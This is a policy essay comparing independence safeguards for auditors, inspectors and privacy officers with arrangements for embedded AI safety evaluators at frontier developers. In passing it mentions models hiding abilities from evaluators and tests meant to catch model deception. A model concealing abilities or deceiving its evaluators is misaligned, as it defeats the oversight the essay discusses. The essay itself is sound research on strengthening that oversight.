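Bamberger and Mulligan give much of the credit in the United States to people outside the companies. From the mid-1990s the Federal Trade Commission used its broad power over "unfair and deceptive" practices to investigate companies, publicise bad behaviour and hold workshops where campaigners could confront executives. Forty-five states passed laws requiring companies to tell people when their data had leaked, and journalists took more interest. A privacy officer could therefore point to an investigation or a rival's embarrassing leak when warning of trouble.

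This helps explain why studies of vague laws reached different conclusions. Edelman found that vagueness let companies decide for themselves what counted as compliance, whereas Bamberger and Mulligan found that it gave the officer more power. The effect may depend on who else gets to interpret the law. If a regulator, campaigners and the press can all challenge the company's reading, executives need someone who can predict what those outsiders will accept. Executives who are unlikely to be challenged can choose the cheapest reading and ask the officer to write it up.

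Professional associations helped too. According to TeachPrivacy, a privacy training business, the profession started with a handful of people. By 2013 the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) had more than 12,000 members and offered training and certification. An officer could compare her company's practices with those of others and tell her boss that his plan fell below the usual standard. Associations can also speak to regulators for their members. Miller's *EDPB Adopts Report on the Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024) reports that Ireland's association of data protection officers contributed to the guidance on answering the 2023 survey before the Irish part took place.

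But a certificate is much weaker than a licence. The GDPR requires expert knowledge but no particular qualification, and in the median country only 75% of respondents said their organisation required expert knowledge of privacy law. Someone who loses a certificate can keep working as a privacy officer, and a company that dislikes one certified officer's advice can hire a more agreeable one. A lawyer who helps a client commit fraud may lose her licence and never practise again, which gives her a much stronger reason to refuse.

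Demand from many employers probably protects an ordinary privacy officer's independence more than her certificate does. When hundreds of thousands of organisations need her skills, she can risk displeasing her employer because she can find another job. None of the studies measured this effect directly, and it is weaker for contractors, who may have many clients but also need a reputation for being easy to work with.

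A profession's standards can also suit the industry. The American officers mostly described privacy in terms of managing risk and keeping consumers' trust, rather than as a person's right to control her own data. Bamberger and Mulligan see advantages in this, because consent forms do little to protect people whose devices share data constantly. But consumers may expect less privacy as they get used to being watched, and companies help shape those expectations. The banks' risk officers who encouraged the use of derivatives were also following their profession's idea of good practice.

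### Could AI evaluators do the same?

AI evaluators have few of these advantages so far. The European code's drafters expected its safety chapter to cover at most about 15 companies. If each employed 50 evaluators, developers would employ 750 in total, and an evaluator who fell out with one company might find that managers at the others already knew about it. Government institutes and outside research groups add some jobs, but the market is still far smaller than the one for privacy officers.

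Nobody needs a licence to test a frontier model, and no professional body can discipline someone who does it badly or hides the results. The FRONTIER Act would license the organisations that verify the largest developers' safety, but not the individuals who work for those organisations or for the developers.

Certification has started to appear, mostly for related jobs. The IAPP has offered a certificate in AI governance since 2024. ISACA, an association for IT auditors, launched one in AI audit in 2025, open to people with certain audit or accounting qualifications. In the same year the International Organization for Standardization published requirements for bodies that certify companies' AI management systems. These could help developers fill the internal audit posts that the European code describes. The certificates don't show that someone can elicit an ability that a model is hiding,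 or can tell whether a virology test measures anything dangerous. A certificate in those skills would be hard to design while researchers still disagree about the methods, and it could quickly go out of date.

Shared written standards might be more useful for now. Ruth, the invented evaluator, had to decide alone whether to count her six crashed tests as failures. If evaluators at several organisations had agreed that a crashed run is not a result, and that every report must state the number of crashes on its first page, she could have cited those rules instead of defending her own judgment to a researcher she admired. Her manager could still have overruled her, but he would have been openly breaking a standard that people outside the company knew.

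Developers have most of the expertise and would probably want to lead the writing of such a standard, which could produce rules that describe whatever they already do. Evaluators from government, universities and independent groups would need enough votes to require tests that developers find inconvenient. A regulator could give the standard some force by asking companies to explain each departure from it, much as the Federal Trade Commission gave American privacy officers something to cite.

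Legal protection is easier to copy from the GDPR, since it doesn't depend on the number of employers. A law could forbid developers to instruct evaluators on their conclusions, let them dismiss the head of evaluation only for just cause, and require them to record their reasons whenever they reject her advice. The German rule and the European survey suggest that without a just-cause requirement, a reorganisation can serve as an excuse for dismissal, and that without a duty to record reasons, most organisations won't record them consistently. Because there are so few developers, a regulator could read all of these records, which European privacy regulators could not do for 700,000 organisations.

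## What do studies of auditors show about independence?

A rule against dismissal does little to protect an auditor whose client can hire someone else next year. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told a team of economists that the audit reports were unreliable. The economists and the regulator then picked about half the plants at random and changed who chose, paid and checked their auditors.

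In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) measured the pollution itself as well as what the auditors wrote about it.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Under rules that the state's High Court introduced in 1996, plants with a high potential to pollute had to submit an audit every year. An auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the water and air, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. Auditors needed technical qualifications, had to renew their certificates every two years and couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates, and plants that filed no report risked closure.

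Plants still shopped for lenient auditors. They reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Duflo and colleagues infer from this gap that many auditors weren't taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The old system continued at 240 of them. The researchers assigned each of the other 233 a randomly chosen auditor, whom the plant had to accept. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the measurements, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their figures matched the colleges'. The most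 accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old system, whose auditors had no reason to expect a check. Auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, most of them only just within it. The colleges found that 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. Some plants were much cleaner than their reports, which suggests that auditors sometimes wrote down a passing number without taking a measurement.

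The reform cut false passes by about 80% but didn't end them. Auditors under the new system still reported particle levels just within the limit at 39% of plants, compared with 14% in the colleges' measurements.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the other plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because of lower water pollution. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings roughly halves it, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

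The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose, because the plants that cleaned up were the dirtiest ones. When inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's power over 70% of the time. For readings less than 50% above the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time. Honest reports therefore seem to have reduced pollution mainly at plants that expected punishment. An honest report on an AI model might achieve less under the proposed FRONTIER Act, which has no automatic penalty for a developer that rejects its verifier's advice.

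### Which parts of the reform mattered

Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each part of the reform contributed, because they introduced the parts together. They had too few plants to test them separately, and some parts would probably fail alone. If a central fund pays the auditor but the plant still chooses her, she still gains from a reputation for leniency. If someone else assigns her but the fee is too low, she can't afford to take the measurements. And if she earns more but nobody checks her work, she can still invent the figures.

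The higher fee probably mattered less than it might seem. The researchers estimated that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than skipping it, while the average fee rose by only 21,000. An auditor who became honest would have earned slightly less per plant than before. Something else must have made honesty worthwhile, most likely the risk that a re-check would expose her.

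There is some evidence that two parts of the new system, pay for accuracy and re-checks, each helped. When pay for accuracy began, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, with no such rise under the old system. The timing is consistent with an effect of the bonus, but the bonus started for everyone in the new system at once, so another change at the start of that year could have contributed. There are also tentative signs that re-checks helped by themselves. Audit firms that had recently been re-checked reported more accurately at plants under the old system, perhaps because they realised that someone might check those plants too.

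The study has stronger evidence about the auditors themselves, because nine audit firms worked under both systems in the first year and 15 did in the second. The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new system, so better firms joining that system can't explain the results. Gujarat already had auditors who could measure pollution accurately, and they did it much more often when the new system rewarded accuracy.

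This is encouraging for anyone who worries, after the laboratory work on bias, that reviewers can't be impartial about a client. But many of the Gujarat auditors seem to have made up numbers, presumably knowingly, and re-checks can deter lying more easily than they can correct a sincere belief that the client is right.

The reform's benefits might also fade. The experiment lasted two years, and Duflo and colleagues note that the people doing the re-checks could eventually collude with the auditors. The researchers estimate a cost of $1,300 per plant and a benefit of $7,300 from cleaner air and water, but call these figures far from definitive.

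### Re-checking an AI evaluation

Re-checks are probably the easiest part of the Gujarat reform to copy at an AI company. An outside team could rerun a random fifth of the company's evaluations. If an evaluator slanted one result, the team would have a 20% chance of re-checking it. If she slanted five, the chance of at least one re-check would rise to about 67% (1 − 0.8⁵), and with ten it would be 89%. Even a fairly small programme could therefore deter evaluators from slanting results habitually, though not from doing it once before an important release.

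Ruth, the invented evaluator, counted six crashed attacks as failures. A second team could soon find out whether she was right by repairing the software and rerunning the attacks. If she had known another team might do this, she would probably have repaired the software herself.

Re-checking works less well when the evaluators have to use judgment. Two competent chemists should get the same reading from the same chimney, but the chemists who tested Claude Mythos 5.1 disagreed about whether it was as useful as an expert or no use at all. A second panel might disagree just as much, and that would be little evidence about anyone's honesty. Someone would also have to decide what to do when the two teams' results differ. In Gujarat the colleges' figures were treated as correct, but no body has that standing for AI models.

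A regulator that collected enough results could also look for the pattern that exposed the Gujarat auditors. If developers' scores fell just below their own thresholds far more often than chance would predict, the regulator would have reason to investigate. The pattern alone wouldn't prove cheating, because a developer might add just enough safeguards to get under the threshold. Duflo and colleagues considered the same innocent explanation for the plants and used the re-checks to rule it out.

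Random assignment would be harder to copy. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the study's first year, and any of them could measure the pollution at a textile plant. Far fewer organisations can test a frontier model, and each needs time to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest that in fields where an auditor has to learn a client's books, assigning her for longer than a year may be better. But a longer assignment also gives her more time to get to know the people she audits.

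### Factory auditors who went back

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examines what happens when auditors return to a client. Clothing brands and other multinationals pay auditors to visit their suppliers' factories and look for child labour, unpaid wages, blocked fire exits and similar violations. The audits don't always work. In 2012, weeks after auditors had certified a factory in Pakistan, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits.

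The data came from one of the world's largest factory-auditing companies and covered 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. Short and colleagues compared audits of the same factory at different times and accounted for auditors' tendency to find fewer violations with each successive audit. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations.

| Feature of the audit | Difference in violations recorded |
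|---|---|
| Someone on the team had audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer |
| The factory or its agent paid, rather than the brand | 0.6 fewer |
| Best-trained member had taken one more of the audit company's courses | 0.14 more |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | 0.35 more |
| Mixed team, compared with all-male | Nearly 0.5 more |
| Someone on the team had a graduate degree | No clear difference |

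Auditors who had worked at the company longer also recorded more violations, though each extra year added less than the one before. Auditing experience therefore seems to make auditors more thorough, while experience with a particular factory seems to make them slightly less thorough.

The effect of familiarity is small, about 4%. It might be larger for an AI evaluator, who sees the people she evaluates every day, not only at inspections. Teams with a returning member may have grown friendlier with the managers, or they may have looked for the problems they found last time and missed new ones. Short and colleagues can't tell which. An AI company could put more distance between evaluators and developers if the problem is friendliness, or give the evaluators different tests if it is habit.

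A third possibility is that returning auditors were right to record fewer violations, because they knew which apparent ones were harmless. No one re-checked these audits, so the study shows how many violations auditors recorded but not how many there were. The count also ignores severity, so a locked fire exit counts the same as a missing first-aid kit.

The difference associated with who paid is about twice as large as the effect of familiarity. Brands nearly always decided who would pay, so the difference probably didn't come from bad factories buying lenient audits. The difference is still much smaller than the gap between the two systems in Gujarat, in one of which plants also chose the auditor and the regulator rarely checked her work. Having someone other than the developer pay for AI evaluations might therefore have only a modest effect on its own.

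None of this was a randomised experiment. The company mostly assigned auditors by language and availability, which makes it less likely that lenient auditors went to particular factories, but Short and colleagues accept that unmeasured factors could have affected the results. The findings on gender are also hard to interpret for AI. One explanation is that most of the factory workers were women who spoke more openly to female auditors, and a language model has no such preference.

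Short and colleagues recommend rotating auditors between factories, but several managers at auditing firms told them that sending the same person back saves time because she already knows the site and the staff. According to Thomson Reuters, a 2015 paper in the Accounting Review found that encouraging financial auditors to be sceptical improved their work, but that this benefit disappeared or reversed when auditors rotated.

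The factory study gives little support for the compromise of replacing half of an evaluation team each year, because it counted a team as familiar if even one member had been to the factory before. It doesn't show whether a newcomer would make her colleagues more thorough or learn from them what to ignore.

### Auditors on the payroll

Firms pay their internal auditors, and having those auditors report to the board's audit committee is supposed to make up for that. If it does, firms with more independent internal auditors should have fewer scandals.

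*Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?* (Ege, 2013) examined 617 American firms between 2000 and 2009. Ege used government enforcement actions and settled shareholder lawsuits to identify misconduct, which he defined as credible allegations that executives had deliberately broken the law, for example through fraud or bribery. He scored the quality of each firm's internal audit from a survey by the Institute of Internal Auditors. The score covered the auditors' experience, certifications and training, the size of the audit unit, its relationship with the audit committee, and whether the firm used audit jobs to train future managers.

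The chance of misconduct in a given year was 9.9% overall, and about 2.3 percentage points lower at a firm whose audit quality was one standard deviation above average. But when Ege separated competence from objectivity, only competence was linked to less misconduct.

The apparent unimportance of internal auditors' independence may have more to do with how researchers measure it. Abbott and colleagues (2016), in *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality*, cite an earlier survey in which 96% of chief internal auditors agreed that they reported to the audit committee. When nearly every firm has the same reporting line, it can't explain why some firms behave better than others. Abbott and colleagues warn that a measure based on the formal line alone might capture only a "ceremonial structure".

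One study measured independence by asking 189 chief internal auditors at large American companies how much say the audit committee and management each had over their work. It measured competence by the hourly cost of the audit staff. Neither independence nor competence improved the quality of a company's accounts without the other.

The value of detecting problems might depend on how often auditors report them, and vice versa. Suppose there are 100 problems and better training raises the share an auditor finds from 40% to 80% (all rates here are invented). If she reports only 10% of what she finds, the training produces four more reports. If she reports 90%, it produces 36 more. Money spent on experts is therefore mostly wasted if management can stop them from reporting what they find.

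This finding may be consistent with Ege's. Competence could be linked to less misconduct on average if most firms' auditors already had some independence. A British study, *Internal audit quality and earnings management*, also found that competence did more than independence to limit accounting that makes a company's profits look better.

As with the banks' risk officers, well-run firms may have both better auditors and less misconduct. Ege controlled for the quality of the board and the external auditor, which removes some of this problem but probably not all. The data also include only misconduct that came to light. If good internal auditors help expose misconduct, the data would understate their effectiveness.

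Ege found that after a scandal, firms hired more experienced and better-qualified auditors but didn't improve the auditors' objectivity any more than similar firms without a scandal. They may have thought the problem was competence. But hiring experts also lets executives show that they are taking the matter seriously without giving up any control. If an AI company responds to an embarrassing incident by hiring famous researchers to evaluate its models, it is worth asking who controls their work.

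### Audit as a route into management

An internal auditor who reports to the board can still care more about managers' opinion of her than the board's, because she hopes to become a manager. Messier, Reynolds and colleagues (2011) found in *The Effect of Using the Internal Audit Function as a Management Training Ground* that more than half of companies with an internal audit unit either hire auditors to move them into management later or give existing employees a short spell in audit before promoting them.

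Rotating future managers through audit gives them a view of the whole business, and ambitious people may be more willing to work as auditors if the job can lead to a management post. But an auditor who expects to work for the head of sales in two years has a good reason not to embarrass him now.

External auditors seem to share this concern. Messier and colleagues found that they charged higher fees to companies that used internal audit as a training ground. In an experiment, external auditors also rated the internal auditors at such companies as less objective, though no less competent. These findings are evidence about the internal auditors' reputation, not their conduct, and the higher fees could partly reflect other differences between the companies.

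*Rotational internal audit programs and financial reporting quality* (Christ, Masli and colleagues, 2015) provides better evidence of actual harm. Christ and colleagues interviewed 11 heads of internal audit and two audit committee chairs, then compared companies' accounts. Companies that rotated staff through internal audit had significantly lower-quality financial reporting. The difference was smaller where the audit unit had stable leadership or where the audit committee or management oversaw it closely. Because companies choose whether to rotate staff, rotation may not have caused the weaker reporting. Christ and colleagues still think companies that rotate staff should adopt such safeguards.

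The risk is greater when the head of audit holds the job as a temporary rotation. FM magazine's *Rotation model presents a challenge to internal audit independence* describes safeguards that the Institute of Internal Auditors recommends for this case. The audit committee should help choose and evaluate the head of audit, and should look closely at how she audits the department she came from and expects to return to. If possible, she should also report to someone outside that department.

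At an AI company, the most attractive next job for a safety evaluator may be on the team that builds the models, because the work is prestigious and she already has many of the skills. This can affect her even without a promise from the company, if she notices that evaluators who got on well with the research leads moved up while those who delayed a launch stayed where they were. A record of where former evaluators went, and what they had reported before they left, would show whether this pattern exists.

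### Internal audit for frontier AI

Gomez and colleagues describe how an AI company could set up internal audit. A chief audit executive would draw up a plan based on the company's main risks for the board to approve. Her team could then examine the models, the systems around them (such as the security protecting their weights), or the company's decision-making. Gomez and colleagues want the auditors to report to the board, work separately from the product and safety teams, and have no incentives tied to developing or releasing models. Former members of a technical or safety team would need a cooling-off period before auditing controls they had recently helped to design.

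The research on other companies gives some support for reporting to the board, provided that the board has real influence. Abbott and colleagues' results suggest that a board committee should not only receive the reports but also have more say than management over what the auditors examine, and probably over the chief auditor's pay and dismissal. A company could easily adopt the reporting line and still leave these decisions to the chief executive.

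Competence has the most consistent support, from both the factory auditors and the internal audit studies. It is also hard for AI companies to achieve. Gomez and colleagues point out that a company's own staff understand the models but may not know how to run an audit, while professional audit firms have the opposite problem. The factory study suggests that training in auditing would help more than further academic qualifications, though inspecting factories is very different from inspecting frontier models.

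The argument for separating auditors from the safety team rests mainly on analogy. Separation would stop auditors from judging their own work, but none of the auditing studies compared auditors who worked apart from the people they audited with auditors who worked alongside them. Separated auditors could also lose the informal knowledge that helps them decide where to look.

The cooling-off period is also an analogy. Gomez and colleagues take it from the Basel Committee, which writes international standards for bank supervision, rather than from a study of whether it works. It covers only the auditor's previous job, whereas Christ and colleagues' findings concern companies where auditors later move into management. A company could address those later moves by barring auditors from joining a team they had audited in the past year. But the field has so few qualified people that restricting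 moves in both directions could leave hardly anyone willing to take the job.

Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent head of audit inside the company who brings in outside specialists when needed. This would keep the most sensitive information in-house and let the arrangement change over time. The British bank Monzo, for example, outsourced all its internal audit in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024. Gomez and colleagues also argue that outsiders make an audit more credible, citing surveys in which people trusted external checks more.

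But trusted auditors aren't necessarily accurate. The Gujarat auditors were outsiders too. Abbott and colleagues list heavy use of outside providers as a possible threat to independence, because the in-house auditors may fear for their jobs. Who chooses and pays the specialists, and who checks their work, probably matters more than whether they are employees. A board committee could choose them and fix their fee in advance, and a second team could repeat a random sample of their tests. Gomez and colleagues discuss four main choices (what to audit, who does it, how often, and with what information), but such re-checks aren't among them.

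There is little direct evidence on how often to audit. Other industries typically audit high-risk areas once a year, but major AI models come out roughly every 110 days, according to figures that Gomez and colleagues cite. An annual audit could therefore miss three releases. They suggest quick reviews of six to eight weeks when something unexpected happens, and automatic monitoring of systems such as access controls. Both seem sensible, but neither has a track record at AI companies.

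The case for giving auditors good access to information rests mostly on logic. An auditor who sees only policies can confirm that they exist, but not that anyone follows them. Gomez and colleagues cite Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had risk registers and incident procedures but still failed to fix known security flaws before a huge data breach in 2017. They say that when a company withholds technical information, auditors should offer only limited assurance and explain what they couldn't check. The board would then at least know what the audit had missed.

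AI companies could replace some of these analogies with evidence of their own. There are too few frontier developers for an experiment comparing companies, but a single developer runs many evaluations. It could randomly assign some evaluations to people who had worked with the team that built the model and others to people who hadn't, then have a third group rerun a sample from each. Within a year or two, the company would have some idea of whether familiarity made its evaluators more lenient, better informed or both.

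## Do inspectors stay independent when they share the company's premises?

Aviation regulators let a manufacturer's own engineers approve parts of its aircraft, while nuclear and bank regulators station their own staff inside the companies they supervise. Both arrangements give reviewers better access to information, but also have them work alongside people with a stake in their findings. In autumn 2026, AI developers began trying a similar arrangement with embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with nearly the same access as employees.

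### Boeing engineers who acted for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American airliners, has relied on company employees for decades. It used to appoint individual Boeing engineers, who dealt directly with FAA specialists. In 2009 it switched to an Organization Designation Authorization, under which Boeing chose and managed the engineers. One of these engineers, paid by Boeing, might check that a wiring design meets a safety rule and then approve it on the FAA's behalf. When Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees did this work, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

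The 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated the nose was too high. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from a single sensor set it off repeatedly, and the two crashes that followed killed 346 people.

In *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the House transportation committee traced how information about MCAS failed to reach the FAA. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS switched on by mistake, and described the result as catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing didn't tell the FAA about the test. At a 2013 meeting, Boeing staff worried that presenting MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification work and pilot training. They decided to describe it to outsiders as part of an existing system,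 and an engineer authorised to represent the FAA agreed.

The committee also published results from a November 2016 Boeing survey of the employees who did this work. Of the 523 who responded, 39% had perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. These answers don't show how often pressure changed a decision, and "potential" pressure could include an ordinary deadline. But if a quarter of a regulator's representatives worry about reporting pressure, the regulator can't assume that few reports mean little pressure.

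The FAA's own staff made mistakes too. According to *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight of the 737 MAX 8* (2021), by the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing by November 2016. By then, Boeing had made MCAS considerably more powerful. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key FAA certification engineers did not. The House committee also described cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own specialists, a problem that replacing every Boeing engineer with a government employee wouldn't have solved.

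### Why the FAA still delegates

The main argument for delegation is that the FAA couldn't do the work alone. Its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators in March 2019 that taking over all the delegated work would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Boeing's engineers also know the aircraft better than an official who sees only the finished documents. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the system was effective and worth keeping, with some improvements.

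Aviation's safety record somewhat supports this argument. In the ten years before the second MAX crash, accidents on American airlines killed one passenger, and the FAA delegated heavily throughout that period. But delegation was only one of many influences on that record, and many of the aircraft were older designs that the FAA had certified under earlier arrangements.

A regulator of frontier AI would face a similar staff shortage and an even larger knowledge gap, so it might be tempted to accept the signatures of a company's own evaluators. Those evaluators would then have a public duty, which could help someone like Ruth, the hypothetical evaluator whose six tests crashed, insist on rerunning them, though her manager would still decide her pay.

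### What the reform law changed

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires the FAA to approve the individual engineers whom a manufacturer selects to act on the agency's behalf. The law also protects their communication with the FAA, bans the manufacturer from interfering with their work, and limits how far the FAA can delegate decisions about critical new design features. These rules are meant to give the engineers some independence while letting the FAA keep using their knowledge.

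A legally required panel of 24 experts examined the results at Boeing, using seven surveys, more than 250 interviews and over 4,000 pages of documents. In February 2024 it reported that Boeing had improved the unit's structure by giving the engineers' ordinary managers fewer chances to interfere. But it concluded that the new structure "still allows opportunities for retaliation to occur", particularly through pay and the ranking of staff for furloughs. The European AI code does less than this law to prevent the same problem.

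The pressure hadn't disappeared either. In September 2025 the FAA proposed $3.1 million in fines against Boeing for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged that in one case a Boeing employee had pressed a member of the unit to approve a 737 MAX that the member had decided didn't comply, so that the company could deliver it on schedule.

The FAA nevertheless kept the system. It renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years from June 2025. That September, it let Boeing resume issuing final airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing and FAA staff issuing them in alternate weeks. This gives the FAA a regular sample of its own decisions to compare with Boeing's, somewhat like the re-checks in Gujarat.

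### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing resident inspectors at power plants in 1978 and expanded the programme after the Three Mile Island accident a year later. Most sites have at least two. They walk through the plant, watch tests and maintenance, and read the log in which workers record faults.

Federal rules require nuclear plants to give inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) free office space and "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". Plant staff may not warn each other that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. The NRC, not the plant, chooses the inspectors, pays them and decides when they leave. Industry fees cover most of the NRC's budget, but a plant that dislikes an inspector can't withhold its fee.

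The NRC also tries to stop residents from becoming too close to the plant:

- They can normally spend no more than seven years at one site.
- They, their spouses and their minor children can't own shares in companies on a list of nuclear businesses.
- NRC guidance warns them against social relationships with plant staff that could compromise their objectivity or appear to, and managers visit to see how they deal with the plant.

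No study has compared otherwise similar plants with different limits on how long inspectors stay, so it is hard to tell how much these limits help. In seven years, an inspector can learn a complicated plant but also make friends there. Short and colleagues' study of clothing factories gives some reason to expect returning inspectors to record slightly fewer problems, but the inspectors in that study visited only occasionally.

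Inspectors who work on site can still miss serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to contain the coolant. The Government Accountability Office found in 2004 that the resident inspectors had known of some warning signs but hadn't recognised their importance. The plant's staff had treated the signs as routine, and the inspectors may have adopted that view from them or made the same mistake independently.

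The other failure at Davis-Besse happened at NRC headquarters. In late 2001, headquarters staff considered ordering the reactor to shut down for an inspection by the end of December, but then let it run until February. The NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to limit the cost to the company had strongly influenced this decision, but the NRC's chairman disputed this finding. If the inspector general was right, headquarters staff gave way to the company's interests even though they did not work on its premises.

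### Bank examiners who deferred

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York also stationed examiners inside the banks it supervised. After the financial crisis, its president asked David Beim, a finance professor and former banker, to investigate what had gone wrong. Beim's *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) described supervisory staff who deferred to banks and were often afraid to speak up within the Fed. One employee told him that "within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in".

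If the employee was right about the three weeks, limiting how long examiners stayed at a bank would have changed little, because newcomers were copying colleagues who already deferred. Beim's report relies on interviews conducted just after a disaster, when people had reasons to blame the culture rather than their own decisions. It didn't test whether resident examiners were softer on banks than visiting examiners. However, the interviewees were criticising their own institution, which makes their accounts more credible than praise would have been.

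Carmen Segarra's case suggests the culture persisted for a while after the report. The New York Fed hired Segarra in 2011 to examine Goldman Sachs and dismissed her in May 2012. Segarra said her superiors had pressed her to soften her finding that the bank had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and in 2014 ProPublica and *This American Life* published extracts in which Fed staff discussed Goldman cautiously. The Fed denied dismissing her over the finding, and a judge dismissed her lawsuit without a trial.

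On-site examiners can also be placed in the wrong units. The New York Times reported in 2012 that about 110 examiners from two regulators worked inside JPMorgan Chase, but none worked in the investment unit that had just lost billions.

### What AI evaluators asked for

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited bank supervision when he called for every frontier developer to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Gyges (2026) quotes his pledge in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* Under the pledge, evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised employee-like access too.

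On September 18, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations set out what they thought such a promise should involve. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter with five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent of the developer, control what they write and disclose conflicts of interest. No developer owns them, does other significant business with them or pays them according to their findings.
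2. Each developer brings in several organisations with different expertise and lets them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and evidence, after a time-limited redaction process, and can speak to the board without a filter.
4. They have protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that will continue if their findings are unflattering.
5. They have the same access as senior employees doing comparable work, including private conversations with relevant staff.

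The signatories include the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, but also staff of METR and Transluce, two non-profits that have since taken embedded work. Evaluators want more access and secure funding, but that doesn't make the conditions unreasonable. The fourth condition addresses the weakness the expert panel found at Boeing. Critics such as Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, also question the independence of the Forum's members because of who funds them.

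### What the companies agreed to

The two developers with the best-documented programmes have offered different terms. OpenAI published principles for outside assessors four days after the letter. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), these include time for the company to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay is sensible for a security flaw, but an assessor's report could then describe a problem as solved when the public had never known it existed.

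In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. Сизов's Ukrainian news article *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) reports, citing the company, that the team has six members.

OpenAI's programme followed on November 16. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire as the four partners. Apollo Research studies whether models deceive their developers, and Goodfire analyses what happens inside models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to review how well OpenAI's own tests catch problems such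 as deception.

| What the letter asks for | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research and Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access like a senior employee's | Company laptops, office space and roughly the tools that Anthropic's own risk teams use | Selected models and records; Transluce says this isn't comparable to employee-like access |
| Candid conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with an employee who isn't on an approved list |
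| Control over publication | Anthropic can't veto a report, but can require redactions in categories set in advance | OpenAI can request redactions; Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Openness about limits | METR can say publicly whether it considers redactions justified | Both can explain how restrictions affected their conclusions |

OpenAI's restrictions are much tighter than Altman's promise implied. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects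 to deepen the relationships.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, credits OpenAI for choosing capable partners when no law required it to, and thinks the programme may well satisfy the White House Accord. But he considers it a retreat from employee-level access. He also points out that Goodfire's main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers, which makes its role look more like contract work than inspection.

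A company has good reasons to limit outsiders' access during a pilot, and the NRC's rules have had decades to develop. Transluce expects a broader assessment in early 2027, and the terms of that assessment will be better evidence of whether OpenAI intends to keep the promise.

### Access in practice

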